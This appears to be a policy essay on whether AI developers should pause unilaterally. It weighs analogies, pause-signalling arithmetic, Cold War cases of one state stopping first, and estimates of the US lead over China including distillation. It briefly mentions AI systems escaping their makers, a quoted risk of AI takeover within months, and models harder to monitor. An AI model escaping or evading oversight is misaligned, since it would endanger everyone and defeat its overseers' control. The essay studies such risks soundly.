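| Voting for the lesser evil | One side will win, and dropping out helps the worse one | The better side's victory carries no risk of killing everyone |
| Ukraine | The rival won't stop because you do | Ukraine's weapons threaten the invader, not the whole world |
| Nuclear disarmament | Giving up the technology alone leaves a rival with it | A weapon in storage can deter, while a dangerous AI may do harm without anyone choosing to use it |
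| Staying on Twitter | Who leaves affects the character of what remains | The harm is limited, and one more user adds almost none of it |
| The citizens' militia | Stopping a threat becomes the reason for creating another, and nobody asked the public | A government exists that could stop both groups |
| Thirdistan | The response to the threat could itself cause extinction | Goodistan is strong enough to deal with both countries |
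| The competing social network | The safer product is just as deadly until its makers fix it | The makers might really be able to fix it in time |
| The doomsday device | Good people join in because others are worse | Building the device can't make the rival's device safer or useless |

In all of Alexander's examples, the better side's success is fairly harmless. In Pace's, it is about as dangerous as the other side's. Alexander's estimates fall between the two, since even a really good Plan C leaves a risk of nearly 10%. A closer version of his first analogy would be an election between a candidate with a 10% chance of killing everyone and one with a 30% chance. It would be sensible to vote for the first, but also to ask why the election was going ahead and what the first candidate was doing to stop it.

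Pace changes the question as well as the danger. In the Mexican example, he supposes that the government has already disrupted the first militia, and asks whether it should now reward the second or arrest it too. In the nuclear example, Goodistan has disrupted Badistan's plan. Once the original threat is gone, the many-revolvers objection no longer applies, and it is easy to say that the second group should stop. Like Rotblat's story, these examples are about what people should do when the rival is gone, so they don't show what a company should do while its rival is still building.

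The social network and doomsday device comparisons are closer to the real dispute, because in both the rival remains active. The doomsday device is more useful to an employee, who can ask whether the company's device would do anything to prevent the other one from going off. Pace leaves out this question, but Plan C depends on the answer. Alexander has to show that the first safe superintelligence could protect people from later unsafe ones, because otherwise the two companies are just building two doomsday devices.

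### Whether to quit or organise

Pace ends his last example by asking whether he should stay or quit and condemn the company. Alexander has since suggested a third option in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. He proposes that employees who stay form unions or looser groups, and that groups at rival companies make deals with one another.

His example is a *looped transformer*, which he describes as harder to monitor than present models. If OpenAI's managers ordered researchers to build one because Anthropic otherwise would, OpenAI's group could ask its counterpart at Anthropic whether its members would strike if Anthropic tried. If they said yes, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one first. In an extreme case, two unions could begin a pause deal and force it on their companies, and governments could later build on it.

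This is a mutual pause on one kind of work, arranged by people who can see whether their own company is complying. That helps with the ambiguous evidence that Irving worries about. Alexander admits that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer, and that some such deals might be borderline legal. He thinks negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than those between companies.

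The proposal also bears on Alexander's case against quitting. He says a dozen good AI researchers threatening to leave would have so much power because each is worth tens of millions of dollars and is nearly irreplaceable. If so, a capabilities researcher who quits does slow the company down, because nobody is waiting to take the job, whereas someone was waiting to take George's. Alexander can still object that an alignment researcher who quits is just as hard to replace, and that the slowdown helps less careful rivals. The scarcity of researchers therefore makes it matter more who resigns and from where, but it doesn't support one rule for everybody, which is what he objected to in SURA's demand on employees.

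Either way, he thinks they should hurry, because researchers may lose this leverage as soon as 2027 if AI systems start doing AI research by themselves. For people who leave, he recommends legal advice and a very public exit, like Coxon's.

### Brakes and alarms

Seven months before the dispute, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about when slowing down helps. He works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to judge how risky a step would be, and the ability to hold back when necessary.

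Carlsmith's basic argument is that safety work takes time, and that humanity could be destroyed if developers ever lack enough time before the next step. Many opponents of restraint admit that this could happen. Carlsmith says that for those cases, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He thinks the case for at least having the option to slow down, which he calls building the brakes, is quite strong.

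Plan C has a brake of this kind, but it works only while the lead lasts. With a one-year lead, the plan can succeed if alignment takes nine months, but if it takes three years, the careful company has to release its system anyway or let a less careful one win. Alexander would say this is why people should be working on Plan A, but the disagreement is over what to do when Plan A fails.

Carlsmith also thinks restraint could do harm. He worries most that international controls would concentrate power and that restraint could give ground to authoritarian states. A badly run pause could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. It could also create an *overhang*, in which chips and research ideas accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Research into better algorithms is particularly hard to monitor. This makes the wider version of Irving's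 pause, which includes small-scale capability research, both more valuable and harder for outsiders to verify.

He also distinguishes *red-lighting*, halting progress, from *green-lighting*, approving further steps once they are safe enough. Irving's pause includes a red light but ends if rivals don't follow, whether or not further steps are safe enough by then. The public might easily mistake a restart for a green light, so a company that restarts for this reason would need to say so.

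A pause might also help by convincing others that the danger is real. Lifland (2026) makes this argument about countries in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose 75% example Gan used. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then to try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

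A pause could convince people who ignored the same warning in an interview, because it costs a company more than talking about danger, which critics suspect is good marketing. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a company sincerely believes its warnings. Suppose also that a sincere company would hold an expensive pause 40% of the time, and an insincere one only 5% of the time. After such a pause, outsiders should put the chance of sincerity at 77%. If pausing cost so little that an insincere company would do it 30% of the time, the figure would rise only to 36%. A well-paid researcher's resignation is evidence of sincerity for the same reason, since the researcher gives up a large salary.

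A pause works as an alarm only if it hurts the company that pauses. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training, with research continuing, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei had called the delay "very substantial". The two views are compatible, because a delay can set back a company's products substantially while barely affecting when AI becomes dangerous. But a Chinese official looking for evidence that Americans are serious might reasonably give more weight to the estimate of two to three days.

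Anthropic argued in the summer that a lone pause wouldn't start a wider discussion. That now looks too pessimistic, since OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November delay with a proposal, though not with a matching pause.

### The facts in dispute

The following example uses invented numbers to show how bad Plan C's prospects must be for stopping alone to be the better bet. In it, the chance of a global pause is 10%, and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if the pause happens. A campaign for stopping alone raises the chance of a pause to 15% but reduces Plan C's chance of success by a tenth of its original value. The last two rows of the table assume different effects for the campaign.

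| Chance of surviving under Plan C | Effect of the campaign | Overall survival without it | Overall survival with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | Helps the global pause, harms Plan C | 77% | 72% |
| 10% | Helps the global pause, harms Plan C | 18.5% | 22% |
| 75% | Helps the global pause, leaves Plan C unharmed | 77% | 78% |
| 10% | Cuts the chance of a global pause to 5%, harms Plan C | 18.5% | 13% |

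The top row is close to Alexander's view, since he puts the overall risk at 25%. Someone who gives Plan C a 10% chance of success should support the campaign, even if they agree with him about all of the campaign's effects. On these figures, the campaign is worth supporting if Plan C's chance of success is below about 35%. This explains why Alexander and Habryka could argue about tactics without making progress.

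The third row is roughly thezvi's view of moderate restraint, which would then be worthwhile even for an optimist. The last row allows for Alexander's further claim that SURA makes a global pause less likely. If that's true, a pessimist should reject SURA too. Nobody has good evidence on the claim. Coxon's resignation and the November delay both got a lot of attention, but neither shows whether governments moved closer to an agreement.

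Plan C's chances depend largely on how long alignment takes. Lifland doesn't think developers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI systems speeding up the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead. If so, the careful company will reach the last step of Plan C before it has solved alignment, and its lead will have helped very little.

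People also disagree about how bad it would be to stop for too long. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. She considers it unlikely that a halt would last extremely long, because people won't forget about something so valuable. Refusing to stop for fear of an extremely long halt, she says, is like refusing to let someone put out the fire you are in because you might never get warm again. Amodei, who counts the benefits of AI among his reasons against a pause, presumably considers delay worse than Grace does.

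Forecasts of when the danger would arrive changed quickly during the dispute. After METR reported in November on how fast AI research was accelerating, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made 2027 his baseline for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", according to thezvi in *AI #194*. If they are right, Plan C's final stage is close, and careful companies that pause now will use up their lead just when the plan requires it. But hardly any time would remain to negotiate a global pause, which makes an early alarm more valuable.

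thezvi thinks people have changed their forecasts too much, although he sees a real chance of passing the point of no return in 2027. He advises readers to prepare for that and also for reaching 2029 with life looking mostly normal. If the slower forecast turns out to be right, companies will have had time to try a conditional pause several times.

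## Governments that stopped first: germ weapons, nuclear tests and short-range nuclear weapons

No AI company has yet tried Irving's conditional pause, but governments have taken similar risks with weapons. Glover warned that a state that disarmed alone might be destroyed. During the Cold War and just after it, the United States and the Soviet Union each stopped some weapons activities, without disarming completely, before the other had agreed to stop. After Richard Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly built more of them. When Mikhail Gorbachev halted nuclear tests in 1985, the United States carried on testing. When George H. W. Bush withdrew short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, Gorbachev answered within days with cuts of his own.

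### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. One of his reasons was that germs might cause uncontrollable epidemics. Nixon (1969) also backed the aims of a British draft treaty banning biological warfare, though he wanted to clarify parts of it to ensure it had the necessary safeguards.

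Nixon gave up little protection. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, and in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the classified order behind the announcement, he kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. He also told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare", so that they would treat the two separately.

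The order still let scientists study how germs could be used as weapons, as far as defence required. That was reasonable, because it is hard to make a vaccine against an unknown threat. But it meant outsiders couldn't easily tell a defensive laboratory from an offensive one by its experiments.

The United States destroyed its stocks of germ weapons in 1971 and 1972. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, negotiators had always dealt with germ and chemical weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on germ weapons until 1971. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

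At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a far more ambitious germ weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, so the leaders may have approved it while their diplomats were negotiating the ban. The official documents are still secret. Much of what historians know comes from scientists on the programme's civilian side, whose clearances were too low for them to know how the leaders reached their decision.

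### Why the Soviet Union did the opposite

The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, and by the late 1960s it was doing so badly that the military command considered closing it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, since the Americans had concluded that germ weapons had little military use.

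Two men reversed this. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leadership, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's and wanted money for genetic engineering, so he promoted it as a weapons technology. Zilinskas repeats a remark attributed to Ovchinnikov, perhaps apocryphal, that nobody would give scientists money for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's germ weapons directorate.

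Smirnov had to explain why the Soviet Union should expand its program just after the Americans had stopped theirs. Zilinskas thinks he probably argued that the Americans had lied and moved the work to private companies and universities. American and foreign reporters had watched the United States destroy its weapons, but this did not persuade the Soviets. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons buildings that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officers also read American military journals as if they were Soviet ones, where an article about a new weapon usually meant that the government approved of it.

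The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in secret laboratories that the Soviet Union had to develop germ weapons because the United States was still doing so. This is the many-revolvers objection, made about a rival that had already stopped. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude, but they had no way to check them. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the truth and had little reason to pass it on, because exaggerated reports of American strength helped the generals get money.

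So the Soviet Union did cheat, but some of the people who helped it cheat may have believed they were only keeping up.

### How much the secret programme cost the United States

Zilinskas calls the new programme by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world. It ran for about two decades in breach of the convention. It involved several ministries, five institutes of the Academy of Sciences and a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and by most estimates its workforce reached tens of thousands. Scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more suitable for war, in separate projects aimed at people and at crops and livestock.

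American suspicions grew after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected and gave British and American intelligence the first real account from inside the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that it was purely defensive.

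Nixon had promised that American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes, but this monitoring mostly failed. The convention didn't help, because it provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It could also leave the treaty on three months' notice, but this right was of little use to a government that didn't know how large a threat it faced. American doctors might therefore have faced engineered diseases they didn't know how to treat.

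An American germ arsenal would probably have added little, because the United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. An active American programme would also have given Smirnov better evidence. In 1967, when the United States was still building germ weapons, Soviet leaders ordered their own preparations because they believed the American effort was extensive and successful.

By stopping, the United States also avoided accidents with its own weapons like those in the Soviet programme. In 1937 a Soviet scientist developing a plague vaccine unknowingly infected himself and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two others. All three died. In 1972 smallpox drifted from an open-air test onto a research ship and killed several people in its home port. Nixon's decision did not remove the danger from Soviet weapons, so the weak form of the many-revolvers objection is true here.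 But there is no good evidence that the decision made the world more dangerous, and it removed much of the American contribution to the danger.

### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing is the closest historical match to a conditional pause. It began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and was to last until 1 January 1986, or longer if the United States stopped testing too.

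The offer was unclear at first. In April 1985 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied to a proposal from the Center for Defense Information, a research group run by retired officers. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported that the official Soviet news agency seemed to promise a halt whatever the Americans did, while Dobrynin said it could take effect "given the acceptance of other nuclear powers". Eugene Carroll, a retired admiral at the group, found the wording troublesome. The difference Irving describes between "we will stop" and "we will stop if you stop" caused confusion even when only two countries mattered. In the end the Soviets stopped first and asked the Americans to join them.

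Gorbachev seems to have had several motives. In a message to the British prime minister (*Mikhail Gorbachev message to MT*), he announced the moratorium and sought a universal ban. He argued that a ban would slow the arms race because nobody can upgrade nuclear weapons without testing them. The historian Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, describes Gorbachev's "inner moral repugnance" towards the weapons, and colleagues who came to him in shock after signing nuclear documents for the first time. Gorbachev also wanted to win over Western opinion. In August 1986, analysts at the American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts (FBIS 1986) noted how heavily Soviet media played up the favourable response in Western countries and in Congress. A sincere leader would have wanted good publicity too, so this doesn't settle how sincere he was.

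The Reagan administration never joined the Soviet moratorium. When Gorbachev extended it for the last time, in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was "not in our security interests nor that of our friends and allies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The United States wanted to test new warheads it was developing. American officials also complained that the Soviets had rushed through a batch of tests before stopping, which would have made it easier for them to go without testing in the early months.

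The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium. Gorbachev could tell, because the Americans announced most of their tests and seismographs can detect a large underground explosion from the other side of the world. He also kept all his existing warheads.

At home, though, Gorbachev had to reassure both the public and the military. The FBIS analysts thought he was anxious to show that he wouldn't let arms control endanger the country, and he acknowledged that the alarm in letters he had received was "justified". On 8 December 1986 Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986) sent the leadership a secret proposal to let the moratorium lapse on 1 January and resume testing after the first American explosion of 1987. Dobrynin, who had delivered the original offer, was one of the five officials who signed it. A draft resolution published by the Wilson Center (1986) included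 instructions for announcing the end of the moratorium.

The United States held a nuclear test on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February. The Soviet government had tied its restart to an American test, which made it easier to blame the Americans for ending the halt. The Soviet Union had gone almost nineteen months without a test and restarted within weeks of deciding to.

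### What the moratorium achieved

The halt did not persuade Reagan to stop testing, but it may have helped with verification. Western governments had long doubted that the Soviet Union would let foreigners monitor its test sites. In 1986, during the moratorium, it allowed scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, to install seismic equipment near its main test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 the two governments each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions at the test site. In 1990 they ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, with much stronger provisions for verification than the original had.

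It isn't clear how much of this Gorbachev owed to the moratorium. He was also opening the country to inspectors in other areas and making other proposals. In January 1986 he suggested abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated the plan as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, and it led to their summit at Reykjavik and to a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, as the National Security Archive (2016) found in declassified papers. Still, the halt probably helped to get American seismologists in, because they could hardly have asked to check that a test site was silent while the Soviets were using it.

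By stopping, the Soviet Union gave up nineteen months of weapons development. That may have mattered to its weapons designers, but neither country needed its newest warheads to be able to destroy the other. This case also gives little support to the strong form of the objection, since stopping alone did some good and no obvious harm, even though the rival ignored it.

Gorbachev could perhaps have achieved as much while giving up less. Because he extended the halt several times, the Americans had little reason to believe that any deadline was real, and a government that meant to join only if it had to could wait. But if he had stuck to his first deadline, the halt would have ended after five months, before the American seismologists arrived.

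### Bush withdraws short-range nuclear weapons

In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and the Soviet republics began to break away. Thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread across those republics. A treaty would have taken years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wanted fast action on the weapons that worried them most, including nuclear artillery shells.

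On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-based missiles, and would remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviets to do the same. He kept the Trident submarines and the nuclear bombs for American aircraft in Europe. The same newspaper noted that the Tridents could still destroy the Soviet Union's 50 largest cities within half an hour.

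Bush had telephoned Gorbachev before the speech. The next day Gorbachev called his reaction "very positive" but said that the plan was too complex to answer in detail at once, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Yeltsin, then president of the Russian republic, called for parallel Soviet cuts. On 5 October Gorbachev rang Bush with his own list of cuts, which matched the American ones and in some cases went beyond them, according to the History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). He also announced another halt to nuclear tests, this time for a year. Congress imposed an American halt in the autumn of 1992, seven years after Gorbachev had first asked for one.

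Several things made it easy for Gorbachev to follow. Bush had taken up ideas that Gorbachev himself had proposed years earlier, as the National Security Archive (2016) pointed out when it published the records, so Bush's move in September was in some ways a reply to an old offer. The withdrawal would also save money, and Soviet officials calculated how much. Above all, the Soviet government was losing control of its republics. American weapons were no longer the main nuclear danger it faced, and it had its own reasons to want its short-range weapons somewhere safe.

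The two leaders did not put these pledges in a treaty. The NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, describes them as "reciprocal unilateral commitments" that were not legally binding and could not be verified. Even so, it estimates that they took perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons out of service, the deepest cuts ever made. The historian Raymond Garthoff says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* that the arms race ran in reverse during this period.

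It is harder to say how much of the Soviet promise Moscow kept. In a November assessment excerpted by the Center for History and New Media, the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's plan would destroy almost three-quarters of the Soviet Union's short-range warheads if he carried it out. But the agency doubted that he could, and expected him to ask for American help. The Soviet Union dissolved in December. Yeltsin confirmed and somewhat expanded the pledges on behalf of Russia in January 1992, and American officials later accused Russia of breaking some of them. Without inspections, neither side could prove its case. Stored warheads can also be returned to military units, so the cuts were hard to reverse only where each side had destroyed its warheads.

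### Why only one rival followed

| | Germ weapons, 1969 | Nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the state kept | Nuclear and chemical weapons, defensive research | Its whole nuclear arsenal | Long-range nuclear weapons and some bombs |
| Could it see what the rival did? | Hardly at all | Yes | In part, with no right to inspect |
| Could it reverse the step? | Yes, but it would have had to rebuild the programme | Yes, within weeks | Yes for stored weapons, slowly for destroyed ones |
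| What the rival did | Signed a ban and cheated | Carried on openly | Made similar cuts within eight days |

A government's ability to monitor its rival didn't determine whether the rival also stopped. Gorbachev could monitor American testing very well, but the Americans kept testing, while Bush could check very little and the Soviets quickly followed him. Monitoring did limit the harm from stopping alone. Gorbachev knew month by month what he was losing and could end his pause when he chose, whereas the Americans went for years without knowing how large the Soviet germ programme had become.

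The rival's own wishes mattered more. In 1991 both governments wanted the short-range weapons gone, and each mainly needed to know that the other wouldn't take advantage. This roughly matches Grace's stag hunt, in which one player's first move can be enough to get the other to cooperate. In 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to conduct nuclear tests even if the Soviets stopped, so Gorbachev's restraint gave it no reason to stop. The Soviet germ weapons programme could have ended, because some officers wanted to close it, but the people who wanted to expand it had more influence and could deny that the Americans had stopped theirs.

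The three cases had three different outcomes. They make it hard to claim that rivals never follow a state that stops first, or that such a state must lose by stopping, but they are too few to show how often rivals follow.

### How far this carries over to AI

All these governments could accept the risk of stopping because they still had nuclear weapons. The threat of retaliation can deter a government from attacking, but it can't prevent a rival's accident or keep an AI system from escaping its makers. A developer or country that stops building AI therefore has no equivalent protection against the danger that worries people most. It does have some protection against ordinary competition, since a company can keep selling its existing models.

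An AI developer is also likely to lose more by stopping than these governments did, because customers soon leave an old model for a better one, whereas an old warhead still works when the enemy has newer ones. Gorbachev's moratorium lasted about thirteen times as long as the six weeks for which Anthropic delayed its training run in November 2026. A company three months ahead that stopped everything for nineteen months would restart sixteen months behind. If the new leader's better models then let it work 50% faster, the gap would grow by another six months every year. No country in the three cases faced anything like this. The comparison therefore supports short pauses much better than long ones, and suggests a developer should consider how much of its lead it would lose when setting a deadline, and be willing to keep to that deadline.

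Germ weapons are the best parallel for a danger that comes from the technology itself. The Soviet Union gained little identifiable benefit from cheating, and its accidents killed its own citizens. If an AI system is about as likely to harm its makers as their enemies, a rival that continues is also endangering itself, and a developer that stops at least no longer adds to the danger. But the anthrax at Sverdlovsk killed people in only one city. The United States, which had stopped, was safe because it was far away, and distance won't protect anyone from software that can copy itself across the internet.

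Whether rivals could check on one another depends on what a developer stops. The largest training runs need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide, a little like nuclear tests, although outsiders who can see the building can't see what its computers are doing. Research into better algorithms is more like the germ programme, since a small team can do it in an ordinary office and call it something else. Nixon's experience also shows that a developer must be able to prove it has stopped, which people who plan pauses tend to overlook. The United States invited reporters to watch and showed its laboratories to a Soviet minister, but Soviet scientists were still told that it was lying. Embedded evaluators could help here, but only if rivals trust them.

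Before stopping alone, it is most useful to ask whether rivals secretly want to stop too. If Russell is right that the main chief executives each want to disarm but can't do so alone, AI in late 2026 may resemble 1991 more than 1985. Altman promised within a day to match Anthropic's evaluators, a faster response than Gorbachev's to Bush's cuts. But Gorbachev responded by making cuts of his own, while OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delayed training run by proposing common rules. Executives also have to persuade investors who want the technology built, whereas by 1991 few people in either government would fight to keep nuclear artillery shells.

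Bush knew what Gorbachev wanted from Gorbachev's earlier proposals, and he telephoned him before making the announcement. An American AI company that wanted to do the same with its competitors would probably need legal advice on antitrust first.

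## If the United States slowed down, would China catch up?

The US government could order all American AI companies to slow down at once, so antitrust law wouldn't be an obstacle and no company would have to worry that a domestic rival was pressing on. But the order wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so the many-revolvers objection would then apply between countries. Dario Amodei told CBS in September that the hardest dilemma was what to do if China refused to slow down while Western companies did, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026).

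If the United States slowed down, China would probably slow down too, because Chinese laboratories owe part of their progress to following American ones. People who raise this objection often assume that China would continue at about its present speed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, questioned that assumption in December 2026 and concluded that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead more easily than many people suppose. That conclusion strengthens the case for the United States to regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

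### How far behind China is

To measure the gap, researchers take the best Chinese model's score on a test and check how long ago an American model first scored that well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap at about seven months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. It also quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead". Amodei says the lead is seldom more than six to twelve months.

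These estimates are close together, but they depend on the date they measure from. Epoch uses a model's public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead.

The length of China's lag depends on whether it is counted from when an American company first has a model or from when the company releases it. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July, reports that a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu promised a model as good before the end of the year, and that the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. If IAPS is right, China will match Mythos a year after Anthropic first had it and eight months after its general release.

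The gap may also vary with the kind of work. In April, Gradient Flow wrote that the American lead in coding agents was large and not closing. In December, ChinaTalk wrote that coding was where China was closest, partly because Chinese laboratories had copied most heavily there. The gap may have narrowed in between, but the disagreement matters because AI research is mostly software work, and a model that codes well can help build its successor.

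Chan (2026) says in a Brookings Institution podcast that Chinese models offer 90% of an American model's capabilities for less money. That matters to customers, but it doesn't measure how many months China is behind, because the last 10% could take a few weeks or several years.

### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk calls the follower's advantage *drafting*, a term from cycling. A rider just behind the leader meets less wind and can keep up with much less effort. Similarly, an AI company that trails by a few months can use techniques that the leader has already shown to work, and buy datasets and training tasks that have become far cheaper. It can also read the leader's blog posts, hear research gossip or benefit from stolen secrets.

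*Distillation* is one kind of drafting, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Daily Maverick (2026) describes it as querying the stronger model millions of times to build a dataset for training a smaller model to imitate it. This doesn't require a break-in, because the queries go through the same interface that paying customers use. According to the column, American companies also routinely distil one another's models.

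Copying can happen on a very large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax, which sought coding skills. In September it reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. Moonshot, another Chinese company that Anthropic accused, has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

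ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting relies heavily on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power ("compute") for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
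3. Distillation recovers about six and a half of those months for China. The institute calibrated this partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model.
4. Adding that to the seven months that Epoch measures gives a lead of 13 to 14 months.

The third step is the weakest because, as ChinaTalk admits, there is little evidence for it. Chinese engineers getting more out of each chip could also explain why China is closer than its compute predicts. ChinaTalk finds this unconvincing and cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason to expect laboratories short of chips to find better algorithms faster than laboratories that can run more experiments. China has produced some important efficiency gains, but American companies can use them too.

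The second step is uncertain as well. If 16 times the compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, then each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months and a tenfold advantage is worth nearly 11. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander valued a tenfold advantage at one to two years. On his figures, China gains more from drafting than ChinaTalk thinks.

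The estimate of 13 to 14 months is therefore rough, but probably not exaggerated. ChinaTalk says drafting is probably worth a little more than six and a half months, since distillation is only part of it. If American companies' unreleased models add two months to the lead, China would be more than 15 months behind without drafting.

### Drawing level and pulling ahead

If every American laboratory stopped today and no Chinese one did, Chinese laboratories could still copy the latest American models, so they might catch up in about seven months. On their own, they would take 13 or 14 months. Once they caught up, they would have no better American models to copy.

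Once Chinese developers catch up, they could start to pull ahead straight away, though more slowly than they caught up, if copied skills are a sound base for new research. If they can copy results but lack the compute to improve on them, they might stay roughly level with the Americans for another six months. America's lead is therefore about seven months if the worry is that China will match American models, and up to 14 months if the worry is that China will build something more powerful than anyone has.

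In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei says, particularly if China has to push the frontier a long way by itself. He thinks the risk of China catching up would be manageable if it were the only worry about a pause.

### Limits on compute or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow down. The first is to restrict the inputs to AI development, either the amount of compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it.

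Compute limits cost less than one might expect because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. By the conversion above, American companies would lose about three and a quarter months each time they halved their compute:

| Share of its compute that the United States keeps | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting recovers half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
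| All of it | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A sixteenth | None | None | None |

If American companies gave up half their compute, which would be a very large sacrifice, they would still be almost five months ahead by this calculation. If drafting is instead worth a fixed six and a half months, however small the gap, halving American compute would leave a lead of about three months, and keeping only a quarter would leave none.

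It is harder to estimate how much a limit on automated research would shrink the American lead. Suppose automation doubles the speed of research, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic, and American companies give it up while Chinese companies don't. The Chinese companies would be able to automate research to the same degree about seven months after the Americans could. The lead would then shrink by a month every month, and they would catch up 14 months after the limit began. They might gain more slowly, because automated researchers need compute for their experiments. But if automation made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would disappear less than a month after Chinese companies began using it. This kind of limit would be most valuable if AI could rapidly improve itself, but that is also when it would be most dangerous for the United States to be the only country observing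 it.

### Holding models back before release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American laboratories keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Strictly speaking, this isn't a slowdown, because capabilities grow just as fast. It does little about accidents like those of summer 2026, which happened before release. But ChinaTalk thinks American regulation is heading this way, and later releases give Chinese laboratories less to copy.

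The real gap, between the best models in existence, can differ a lot from the gap the public sees. Suppose the Americans are seven months ahead on released models and nine months ahead in reality, and they then hold every model for an extra six months. The effect depends on how much time Chinese laboratories lose for lack of new models to learn from:

| Time that Chinese laboratories lose | Gap between released models | Real gap |
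| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

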